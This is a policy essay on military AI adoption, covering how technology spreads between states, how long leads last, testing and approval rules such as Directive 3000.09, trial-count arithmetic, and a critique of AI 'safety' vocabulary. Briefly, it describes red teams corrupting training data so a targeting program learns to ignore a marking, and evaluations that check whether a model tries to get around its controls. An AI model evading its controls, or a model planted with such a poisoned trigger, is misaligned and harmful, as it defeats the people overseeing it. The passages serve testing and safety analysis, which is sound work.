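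The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it cannot build. It also points to export controls and anti-proliferation treaties, which governments would hardly need if complexity alone stopped weapons from spreading. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes a Chinese military that puts most of its technical effort into absorbing inventions from elsewhere, through purchase, theft, reverse engineering and cooperation with civilian firms. These objections are compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument, since a military can gain a great deal by copying and still fail to match the best American jet.

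The argument about complexity also fits some kinds of AI better than others. A trained model is a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A rival that obtains a model for planning or office work has most of what it needs, but to use one in a stealth fighter it would also have to build the aircraft.

The military that invents a technology doesn't always use it best. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its officers were the world's best at fighting with battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes to support those ships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields that could launch their own attacks. Horowitz points out that a leading military often struggles to change because it believes it is already winning.

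Fear of a rival is a good reason to keep up, but a weaker reason for the leading country to hurry. If AI weapons are hard to copy, the leader has time to test them before others catch up, and if they are easy to copy, arriving first brings only a short advantage. Hurrying would make more sense if a lead were so large that, even briefly, it let one state disarm another. Governments cannot rule out such a lead in future AI, though no lead in aircraft carriers or battleships was like that.

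### Who gains from commercial AI?

Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models makes most sense if the quickest adopters gain an edge from technology that rivals can also buy. Horowitz has studied what determines who benefits in such cases. In his adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires.

Costly innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, because only rich states can afford them, while cheaper ones threaten the leading powers, as YRIS's *Book Review* of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains. Innovations can also be hard to adopt for organisational reasons. A country that can afford aircraft carriers may still be unable to coordinate the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet. The Soviet navy tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 the Chinese navy was only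 starting to become competent after two decades of work.

The theory leads to two scenarios for AI. If military algorithms remain similar to commercial ones, they will spread quickly and narrow the gap between the strongest armed forces and the rest. If the most useful ones come from secret military research, or need more computing power than most countries have, the first countries to develop them will keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz did not claim to know which would happen, but he thought that organisation would matter in both. A system that coordinates a battle needs new kinds of specialist, and commanders have to promote those specialists for the new skills to become established.

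Ding and Dafoe dispute the idea that commercial AI will make countries' armed forces more equal. They class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other technologies before it yields benefits. Horowitz makes the same comparison, but they disagree with him about what counts as adoption. An army that buys one dynamo or one image-recognition program has acquired the technology, but Ding and Dafoe count it as adopted only once it has spread through the army's communications, logistics, weapons and factories. That spread takes decades and favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

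The paper's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Britain had a large electrical industry whose engineers the army could recruit. Russia's officers paid for research and training, subsidised firms and collected foreign designs. They had some success with electric mines, but the country depended on imported transformers and measuring instruments, which Russian factories could not replace when the war cut off supplies. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

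Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole gap in electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills than electricity did. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, the best of them as good as foreign ones, and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. The gap was much smaller than in electricity, which supports their theory. But this is one technology and one pair of countries, as they acknowledge, so it cannot rule out every other cause.

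Ding and Dafoe write that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. Their estimate allows for much earlier use. The Russian navy jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, long before electricity had changed most of what armed forces do. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to help plan their operations in the 2026 war with Iran. Showing that AI has moved faster than electricity did would take evidence of deep changes across logistics, maintenance, training and production.

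Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology widely (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024), whereas many economists and historians thought they rose by dominating a few new industries. The reviewer for Asia Policy (2025) found Ding's book "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

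These theories differ considerably in how much a defence ministry can do by itself. Horowitz's theory emphasises promotion, training and the habits of each service, which a minister can change. Ding and Dafoe think access to a wide pool of ordinary AI engineers matters more than star researchers or the most advanced model, and no ministry can create such a pool by itself. Neither theory supports the belief that buying new models fastest is enough for a lasting edge.

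### How long does a lead last?

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and its lead in stealth aircraft lasted far longer. Scharre (2026), a specialist in military technology, does not expect a comparable lead in drones or AI, because affordable drones and AI are letting smaller states and armed groups do damage that once only a major power could do.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. A state that is behind may therefore be able to get a model about as good as the best one from four months earlier without spying. It still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it. The estimate is an average, so the lag may be longer for the particular abilities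 an army wants.

A better model improves a country's military capabilities only once its forces can use it. Staff must connect the model to military data, often on secret networks. They must also test it, train people and change procedures so that someone acts on the results. Britain's five years of trouble with its Digital Backbone had little to do with the quality of any model.

If state A gets a better model six months before state B gets one of equal quality, but B takes a year less to integrate models, B will have its model in use six months before A does.

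| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the model | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Time to integrate it | 24 months | 12 months |
| Forces can use it | Month 24 | Month 18 |

B's forces have the capability six months earlier, because B gets the model 6 months later but integrates it 12 months faster. A could draw level by cutting its integration time to 18 months. It could also extend its lead in models to a year, though that would be difficult if open models really follow after four months.

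Which state leads after that depends on how much of the work each must repeat for every new model. If they must repeat all of it, B's forces will always use models six months newer than A's. But a force does most of the work of building its networks and organising its data only once. Suppose that, after the first integration, both states can replace an old model with a new one in a month. Then only B has the capability from month 18 to month 24. After that, A's forces get each new model one month after its release and B's forces get an equivalent model seven months after that release, so A leads by six months.

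In this second version, A's slow start leaves it exposed for half a year but does not make it lose the lead. That is a good reason to build networks and train staff early, but it does little to justify rushing each new model into service. B may also have moved faster by testing less. If its system fails in month 20 and repairs take eight months, A will have a working system four months before B's is repaired.

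The value of a six-month lead varies with the task. It could be very valuable in cyber operations, where one side may find a flaw before the other repairs it, but almost worthless in ordering spare parts.

### Deterrence, prestige and industry

Annett and Giordano argue that American prominence in AI signals strength to rivals, gives allies a system to connect to, and lets the United States influence international standards. They also link military AI to the health of industry and to long-term economic power.

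A lead can deter only rivals who know about it, and a lead in software is hard to prove without weakening it. A government can parade a missile without revealing how to stop it. If it shows exactly how its AI finds submarines, the rival's navy may learn to hide them, but if it keeps the method secret, the rival may not believe the claim. Forces can partly solve this by demonstrating results in exercises. A rival may also overestimate what the software can do and be deterred for a while even if the lead is small.

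The argument about standards is more persuasive, since smaller NATO members want their forces to connect with American ones. Prestige is harder to assess. Few foreigners will notice if an air force uses AI to plan its maintenance well, whereas a Moon landing is visible to everyone. Ministers may still value prestige at home, where promising to lead the world sounds better than promising to catch up.

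Economic strength clearly helps armed forces. Ding and Dafoe cite research by Michael Beckley on hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies tended to have more effective militaries. Whether military spending makes an economy more productive is less clear. Such spending has helped to start some general-purpose technologies, but Russian officers could not create an electrical industry with subsidies and test sites. A government that wants an AI industry would probably do better to train engineers for the whole economy than to justify weapons by the jobs they create.

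### Service rivalry, lobbying and inflated threats

Governments may also pursue a lead for reasons they leave out of their strategies. Armed services compete for money and status, and a new technology gives them grounds to claim both. In the 1950s the US Army and the US Air Force each developed its own medium-range ballistic missile, the Jupiter and the Thor, partly because neither wanted the other to control the new weapon.

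Rivalry can also work against new technology. Horowitz describes an air force dominated by fighter pilots that was slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. The Pentagon also declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, met less resistance because it threatened nobody's career. Service politics therefore better explains which kinds of AI a force buys than why ministers want a lead.

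Companies that supply governments benefit when those governments feel an urgent need for their products. Scale AI, which works with governments, published *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) with the subtitle "The Present and Future of Decision Advantage". The paper is not proof that the firm changed any government's policy, and a supplier may be right about its own product. Officials should still want independent evidence of decision advantage.

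Threat inflation is better documented. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and their warnings helped to justify a large American build-up. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* suggests that something similar may have happened with AI. The researchers read 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics. While some American officials and commentators claimed China had won the AI race or soon would, the Chinese writers mostly thought their own forces lagged behind and needed to catch up. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and references to it outnumbered those to all other countries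 combined.

China's defence writers showed little interest in the subject until 2015, shortly after Hagel announced the Third Offset. One of them, Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, cited the American strategy as a reason why China "urgently needs to catch up". The strategy was meant to widen the American lead, but it may have spurred China's efforts to close the gap. The timing does not prove this, because Chinese strategists were also alarmed in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

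The Chinese articles are not neutral evidence either. An engineer at a defence firm, whether Chinese or American, gains from saying that his country is behind. The researchers also chose articles with "military" and "intelligent" in the title, which enthusiasts are more likely to write. Two of the few doubters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The sample ends that year, so it cannot establish what Chinese officers believe now.

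Governments can exaggerate real threats. The Soviet Union built a very large missile force in the 1960s, and China has invested heavily in military AI. Exaggeration does the most harm when it leads a government to believe it has no time to check the claims.

### Which effects of military AI matter most?

Britain's defence and foreign ministries put this question to RAND Europe in March 2024. In one month, the team reviewed about 200 sources, chosen from a list of 1,500, and interviewed more than 50 officials and outside experts. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting expert judgements in a structured form, but it does not measure what AI has done in war.

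The team distinguishes a country's potential for advantage from its propensity for advantage. Potential means the raw strengths AI adds to, such as the economy, the defence industry and the armed forces. Propensity means the ability to turn those strengths into results through good strategy and competent execution. A state with excellent models but confused command has high potential and low propensity. In a later chapter, Black (2026) likewise expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology (*Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*).

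The researchers then chose ten priority issues and rated how bad each could be, from a disadvantage in hostile acts short of war to a catastrophe. Only one of the ten, changes to "defence productivity, mass and lethality", directly concerns what most defence AI strategies promise to improve. Economic disruption, the weakening of international institutions and the use of AI for repression are also among them. In its summary of the work, RAND picks out four areas as the most critical:

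- false information, such as deepfakes, that could mislead leaders in a crisis
- armed groups and other non-state actors that gain new means of attack, at worst biological weapons
- linked changes to the balance between attack and defence, to the risk of escalation, and to nuclear deterrence
- the safety and security risks of a future artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most tasks

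A lead would help with some of these more than others. Better AI might let a country detect deepfakes or find weaknesses in an enemy's defences. It would do less to stop a terrorist group from misusing a model that anyone can download. If a lead made a rival fear for its nuclear forces, that rival might put them on higher alert, which would leave both countries less safe.

Black and colleagues call "deep uncertainty" about AI's impacts one of their most important findings, and they want governments to revise the priorities as evidence improves. They still advise Britain to speed up its investment and adoption, because they think the balance of benefits and risks depends on how quickly and effectively institutions adapt. They also recommend agreeing measures with allies and competitors, including China, to make accidental escalation less likely.

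## What do the strategies ask for in research and testing?

Defence AI strategies tend to mention research and testing together, but the two affect speed differently. A government that wants to lead has a strong reason to fund research, because it creates new capabilities, but a commander who wants a system soon has less reason to welcome testing, which can delay the system or rule it out.

Some research improves testing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), Donald Trump told agencies to prioritise research into AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This research may eventually save time in testing, because engineers who understand why a model fails know where to look for problems. Trump also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and asked for a plan that includes an AI test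 range, if Congress provides the money.

Each of Hegseth's seven projects had six months to produce a demonstration. A good demonstration shows that a system can work, but testing is needed to establish how often it fails and in what conditions.

### Condition, help or obstacle

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the clearest example of officials making testing a condition of fielding. Weapons with autonomous functions must undergo realistic trials whichever purchasing route they take, including the quicker ones. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts.

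Elsewhere, officials argue that testing speeds up the adoption of AI, because soldiers are more willing to use a system they trust. Britain's defence ministry made this argument in 2022. The argument holds only if soldiers' trust matches the system's real performance, since people can also trust a system that performs poorly.

Early testing can save time by finding faults while they are cheap to fix. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the defence department's test policies with four good practices in product development: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital twins (virtual copies of a product), and continually asking users for feedback. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the programmes that take most of the weapons budget largely did not. The auditors also argue, in GAO's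 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible. If they are right, some of the delay that officials blame on testing comes from starting it too late.

In a memorandum on defences against drones signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth treats testing and review mainly as an obstacle. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval and finish the paperwork later. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a counter-drone task force, which makes approval the easier choice.

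Much of this is reasonable. A base under drone attack is already in danger, and a second safety review of the same equipment for the same use produces no new information. The memorandum still allows a repeat review if a material change creates new risk, so how cautious the process remains will depend on which changes officials consider material.

In his June memorandum, Trump demands "rigorous" testing and orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He does not explain how officials should decide whether a test is an unnecessary barrier.

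### Which rules bind?

Most of the rules in this field apply only inside the government that issued them, and ministers can usually change them without a parliamentary vote. Binding rules are orders that officials must obey, but an official who ignores a statement of principle may face no consequences.

| Document | Date | Main point on testing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles for AI | February 2020 | Testing within defined uses throughout a system's life | Department policy; compulsory for AI in autonomous weapons |
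| US responsible AI tenets | May 2021 | Verification and real-time monitoring | Memorandum, which officials treat as guidance |
| US responsible AI implementation plan | June 2022 | Tasks for named offices | Plan; compulsory for AI in autonomous weapons |
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised January 2023 | Realistic trials before fielding, new trials after changes | Binding within the department |
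| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Rigorous testing, standard methods | Binding on agencies, but outsiders cannot enforce it in court |
| UK "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" | June 2022 | Reliability as one of five principles | Ministry policy |
| UK JSP 936 | November 2024 | Assurance throughout a system's life | Binding within the ministry |
| NATO principles of responsible use | October 2021 | Testing within defined uses throughout a system's life | Political commitment by members |

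The American principles took 15 months to prepare. Stanley-Lockman (2021) recounts in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* that the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, held public consultations, expert roundtables and a tabletop exercise. Officials from close partner countries took part in the consultations. The defence secretary then adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that each system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests it for those uses. "Governable" means that staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

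The reliability principle suits a program that counts aircraft on a runway, but it suits a frontier model less well because soldiers may use the same model to write emails and to plan an attack. Testers would first have to decide which uses to test, and someone would have to prevent soldiers from using the model for anything else.

The six tenets that Kathleen Hicks set out in 2021 concern the organisation around the technology. They cover governance, warfighter trust, the product life cycle, requirements validation, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. The implementation plan of 2022 divided them into 64 lines of work, each led by an office. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how projects use the tenets, told NPR that "it's a memo" and "not a department instruction". Her team found in October 2026 that projects followed the tenets unevenly, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's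 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Britain's Ministry of Defence published "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" alongside its 2022 AI strategy. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry also opposes AI weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". It later issued more detailed rules on dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936, which uses "must" for mandatory requirements. These rules apply to office software as well as weapons, so they cover far more than Directive 3000.09. Senior officers in the main defence organisations are accountable for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

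NATO's principle on reliability closely follows the American wording. In 2022 the alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board, whose first tasks included developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The revised 2024 strategy adds plans for an alliance-wide testing network, which would use test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for young technology firms. NATO cannot force members to use the standard or the network.

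NATO members have practical reasons to agree on tests. Stanley-Lockman warned that allies with different ethical standards might refuse to share risks or to operate alongside each other's systems. A shared test method could also save time, because a country that accepts an ally's results does not have to repeat the trials.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department's directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is less strict than requiring a person to approve every shot.

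An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs of staff before formal development begins. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials then check the test results, legal review, operator training and monitoring arrangements. If the algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

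Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are also exempt, as an operator might not have time to choose each target.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirement, so testing is still required. But the three officials who would normally check that testing has happened may no longer be involved.

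The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, and all systems that are not weapons. It probably doesn't cover a program that suggests targets to planners in a headquarters and has no weapon attached. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the whole software-driven kill chain should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring many more programs under the rules, including some that carry out only a small part of the chain.

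The current text dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The department does not appear to have published the update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules.

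### Testing a system step by step

Suppose an army wants a program that marks military vehicles in drone video so that an operator can decide whether to strike them. The operator selects every target, but a wrong mark could still lead the operator to kill a family in a van.

Before anyone tests a program, someone has to write down what it must achieve and where. If the program looks for military vehicles in drone images, the army might ask it to find 90 per cent of them and wrongly mark no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. In a district with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, a program that only just met this requirement would mark about 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its marks would be wrong. A useful requirement therefore also has to specify the expected mix of traffic, the weather, the height of the drone and the consequences of each kind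 of mistake.

The developers train the program on some images and hold back others for testing. They should keep all the images from one flight in the same set. Frames taken a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the program can score well by recognising a scene it has already seen. The test images also need correct labels and must come from places like those where the army will fight. A supplier may own much of the data, so the contract has to give the army access to it. According to the GAO, the defence department is one of four agencies whose policies did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on data and testing.

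In laboratory trials, engineers run the program in simulations and on images they held back from training. They break the results down by season, terrain, vehicle type and video quality, because an average score can hide a serious weakness. Verification checks that the program meets its written specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in real conditions. A program can pass verification and still be useless if the specification omits a common condition, such as vehicles driving at night.

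In adversarial trials, a second team plays the enemy. It may hide tanks under nets, build wooden decoys, jam the video link or break into the network. It may also corrupt the training data so that the program learns to ignore a particular marking. Directive 3000.09 requires trials against opponents who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The team needs freedom and time to invent its own tricks, because a program that can handle last year's decoys may fail against a new one.

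Testers now measure how well operators perform together with a program that marks vehicles. Operators may accept its marks too readily, especially when tired, or lose time checking marks that are nearly always right. An operator who catches a mistake at 20 marks an hour may miss it at 200. A fair test compares their results with those of the same operators doing the same work without the program, because a program that finds more vehicles may also lead to more wrongful strikes.

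Once the program is in use, the army records what it marked and, as far as anyone can find out, what was really there. The army also watches for changes in the terrain, the enemy's equipment or the quality of the video. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its first operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The department also wants proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly when it goes wrong.

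Developers usually have to repeat some of these steps. If the program mistakes tractors for tanks in the operator trials, for example, they collect more pictures of tractors, train it again and repeat the laboratory trials.

It also matters who runs the trials, because testers who answer to the developer may feel pressure to pass a system that is late. In the United States, a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, normally has to approve a large programme's operational test plan. Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 to speed up the use of autonomous systems, one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That should bring lessons from the field to the testers sooner, but it would also put them in the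 same task force as the people waiting to deploy the system.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on a letter in which the project's leaders promise that "evidence will decide outcomes", meaning evidence from competitions, exercises and combat. Combat is a realistic test, but soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failures it reveals. The records are also often poor, because nobody can safely approach a burning vehicle to identify it.

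### Why learning systems are harder to test

An artillery shell obeys well-understood physics, so if it flies correctly at 10 and 12 kilometres, it will almost certainly fly correctly at 11. Inspectors can learn a good deal about a batch by firing a sample from it, and a faulty fuse in one shell does not usually mean that all the others have faulty fuses.

Testers have none of these advantages with a learning system. Its developers did not write the rules it follows, so nobody can read them to look for errors. It may recognise a truck in sunshine and in rain but still miss it in sunshine after rain, when the road reflects the sky. There are so many possible scenes that any test covers only a tiny share of them.

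Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If an enemy finds a paint pattern that hides a tank from one drone, the pattern hides the tank from every drone with the same software. A thousand drones with a 1 per cent failure rate in testing may therefore all fail at once, whereas a thousand shells with the same failure rate will produce about ten duds.

Fixing one fault in a model can cause others. Training it to recognise tractors, for example, may unexpectedly change how it classifies other vehicles. General-purpose language models are also difficult to test because they can give different answers to the same question, and many tasks, such as writing a plan of attack, have no single correct answer to compare them with.

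Unlike shells, software is not used up in testing, so engineers can run it on a million recorded images overnight. Automated trials are therefore easy to repeat, but realistic material to run them on is scarce.

### How many trials are enough?

If trials are independent and represent real use, a system that fails in a proportion *p* of cases has a probability of (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n* of getting through *n* trials without a failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need enough trials that a system with a 1 per cent failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

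To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, the army needs at least 299 trials without a failure, because 299 is the lowest power at which 0.99 falls below 0.05. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 such trials.

Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. If the army replaced its model every 30 days and none of the old evidence applied to the new one, it would need about 10 clean trials a day to meet the 1 per cent standard and about 100 a day to meet the 0.1 per cent standard. It would also finish testing each model just as the next one arrived, unless it tested the new model while still using the old one.

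Running ten trials a day is easy if each one only involves showing the program a recorded image, but hard if each one involves flying a drone over a training area with real vehicles, a trained operator and a team playing the enemy. Flying 299 times over the same desert in the same week also doesn't provide 299 independent trials, because the flights may all fail to expose the same weakness.

Good systems could also fail to meet the standard. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times better than the first requirement, would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The army could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 trials, or about 16 a day.

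Reusing test evidence from one model for the next would reduce the burden, but only some of it can be reused safely. When only the drone's recognition software changes, tests of its engine, radio and controls remain valid, but most tests of the software do not, because the new model may fail on images that the old one handled well. A sensible programme might run thousands of recorded images through each new model overnight, then use its few live flights to test cases where the old and new models disagree. This is much quicker than starting again, but it finds only weaknesses that the recorded images can reveal.

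The rule for reusing existing approvals of counter-drone equipment is similar because it applies to evidence on the same component, configuration or use. Officials would have to decide whether a new model is still the same component, even if the supplier has kept the name.

### Have looser words weakened safety engineering?

These calculations all start from a failure rate that someone considers acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that no democratic body has settled that rate for military AI, and that AI developers have set their own standards instead. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which developers keep the terms of safety engineering but change what they mean.

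Khlaaf and West take their model for handling risk from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and society, through its representatives, should decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of routine living. Because he did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, Khlaaf and West reject the idea that competition with China leaves no time for similar work.

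"Safety" is one of the disputed terms. Engineers call a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings in a particular use. AI researchers often use the word to refer to alignment, or to whether a model has dangerous abilities that someone could misuse. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may be safe in the researchers' sense but unsafe in the engineers' sense because it mistakes a van for a missile launcher.

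A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. It shows that the system meets a limit set beforehand. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set that limit. This gives the developer both jobs that Starr wanted to separate, setting the limit and showing that the system meets it.

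They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. With AI models, the term usually means asking questions until the model produces something harmful. This may reveal flaws, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a headquarters during a battle. General benchmarks have the same limitation. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and would not certify a helicopter because its software did well on general tests.

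An official who has to accept the risk may hear a familiar term and assume that the usual evidence supports it. Khlaaf and West also think the new meanings make safety easier to dismiss. They cite a speech in which Vice-President JD Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building reliable power plants, though power plants are reliable in large part because of traditional safety engineering.

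A defender of the newer methods could reply that they address a problem the older ones were not designed for. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to order spare parts or choose targets, so the developer cannot write a safety case for every use. It can examine whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether the model tries to get around its controls, which an analysis of one logistics program might never cover. On this view the two sets of methods complement each other, with the developer examining the model and the army examining each use. Khlaaf and West accept part of this, since they allow that capability tests can be constructive if people apply systematic safety thinking to them.

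Some learning systems may also be unable to meet the older standards. Safety engineers sort systems into four integrity levels by how often they fail when needed. The 299 trials without a failure would support the failure rate for level 2, and the 2,995 trials would support the rate for level 3. Level 4 requires a system to fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To support that rate, the army would need 29,956 trials without a failure, or about 1,000 a day under a 30-day cycle. Khlaaf and West could fairly answer that a system should not do a job if nobody can test it to the standard the job requires.

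Khlaaf and West argue that it isn't enough for AI to make fewer mistakes than people do, as some of its supporters propose, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection is stronger because copies of a model may all make the same mistake, whereas tired soldiers will make different ones and so have a chance to notice each other's.

Their criticism of the vocabulary is persuasive, especially on safety cases and benchmarks. It is harder to establish whether that vocabulary has led officials to approve unsafe military systems, because companies keep their tests confidential and governments classify how they use the results. American policy now mixes the two vocabularies. In the June memorandum, the White House defines reliability much as an engineer would, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It also asks for "steerability", the ability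 to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives.

Neither definition includes a number. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense wants to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and has the under secretary for research oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A programme manager cannot use the directive to determine whether 299 trials are enough.

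## What happened when the United States put speed first?

Pete Hegseth's Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026 ranks speed above caution more openly than any other published defence AI strategy, so events since then are the best evidence of how that ranking works in practice. The evidence is still limited because less than a year has passed, the department keeps much of the work secret, and some of the weaknesses auditors reported in October 2026 began before Hegseth took office.

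### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wants the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work. One of them, Project Grant, is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which may mean using AI to judge how a rival reacts to American moves. Another, Enterprise Agents, will produce a playbook for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

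The department's AI office includes its measurements of speed in each project's monthly report, so a project leader who fields a tool two months early can show the gain in the next one. The office's figures on use and effect on missions will largely decide which systems get more money. Because Hegseth doesn't ask for a count of errors, a rise in false alarms may not show up unless it is bad enough to spoil a mission.

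He does want one quality check before the department buys a model. The AI office had 90 days to write benchmarks for "objectivity", by which he means truthful answers without ideological "tuning". A model could do well on these benchmarks and still make mistakes in military tasks, such as misreading a radar picture.

The 30-day deadline for putting newly released commercial models into use is also a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth also requires modular systems, so that the department can replace individual components without the main contractor's help. That should make updates faster. It should also help with safety, because staff could remove a faulty model without rebuilding everything around it.

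The monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive only non-statutory requirements, which restricts it more on large weapons than on software. By law, a major weapons programme must complete operational testing before it moves to full production, so the board cannot waive that testing. Most of the rules on using a commercial AI model in a headquarters are the department's own, and the board can waive those.

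Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the board that waives rules. He now also oversees the AI office, which works to field AI quickly and includes the department's responsible AI staff. One senior official can settle disputes faster than three can, but the people most likely to object to a waiver now work for the person who grants it. Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting second-in-command, defends the arrangement in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He says that joining Michael's organisation has let the office move much more quickly, partly because it no longer has to maintain its own business office.

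Hegseth's wording does not make clear what he wants done about testing. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that starts with data sharing and includes test and evaluation. He plainly wants more data sharing, so a blocker to testing could likewise be anything that delays a test, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of those policies. An official could cite the sentence as a reason to hire more testers or to skip a trial.

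Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. These terms let the department use a product for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it.

### What could "imperfect alignment" mean?

In his best-known sentence, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", and some readings of the sentence are much more alarming than others.

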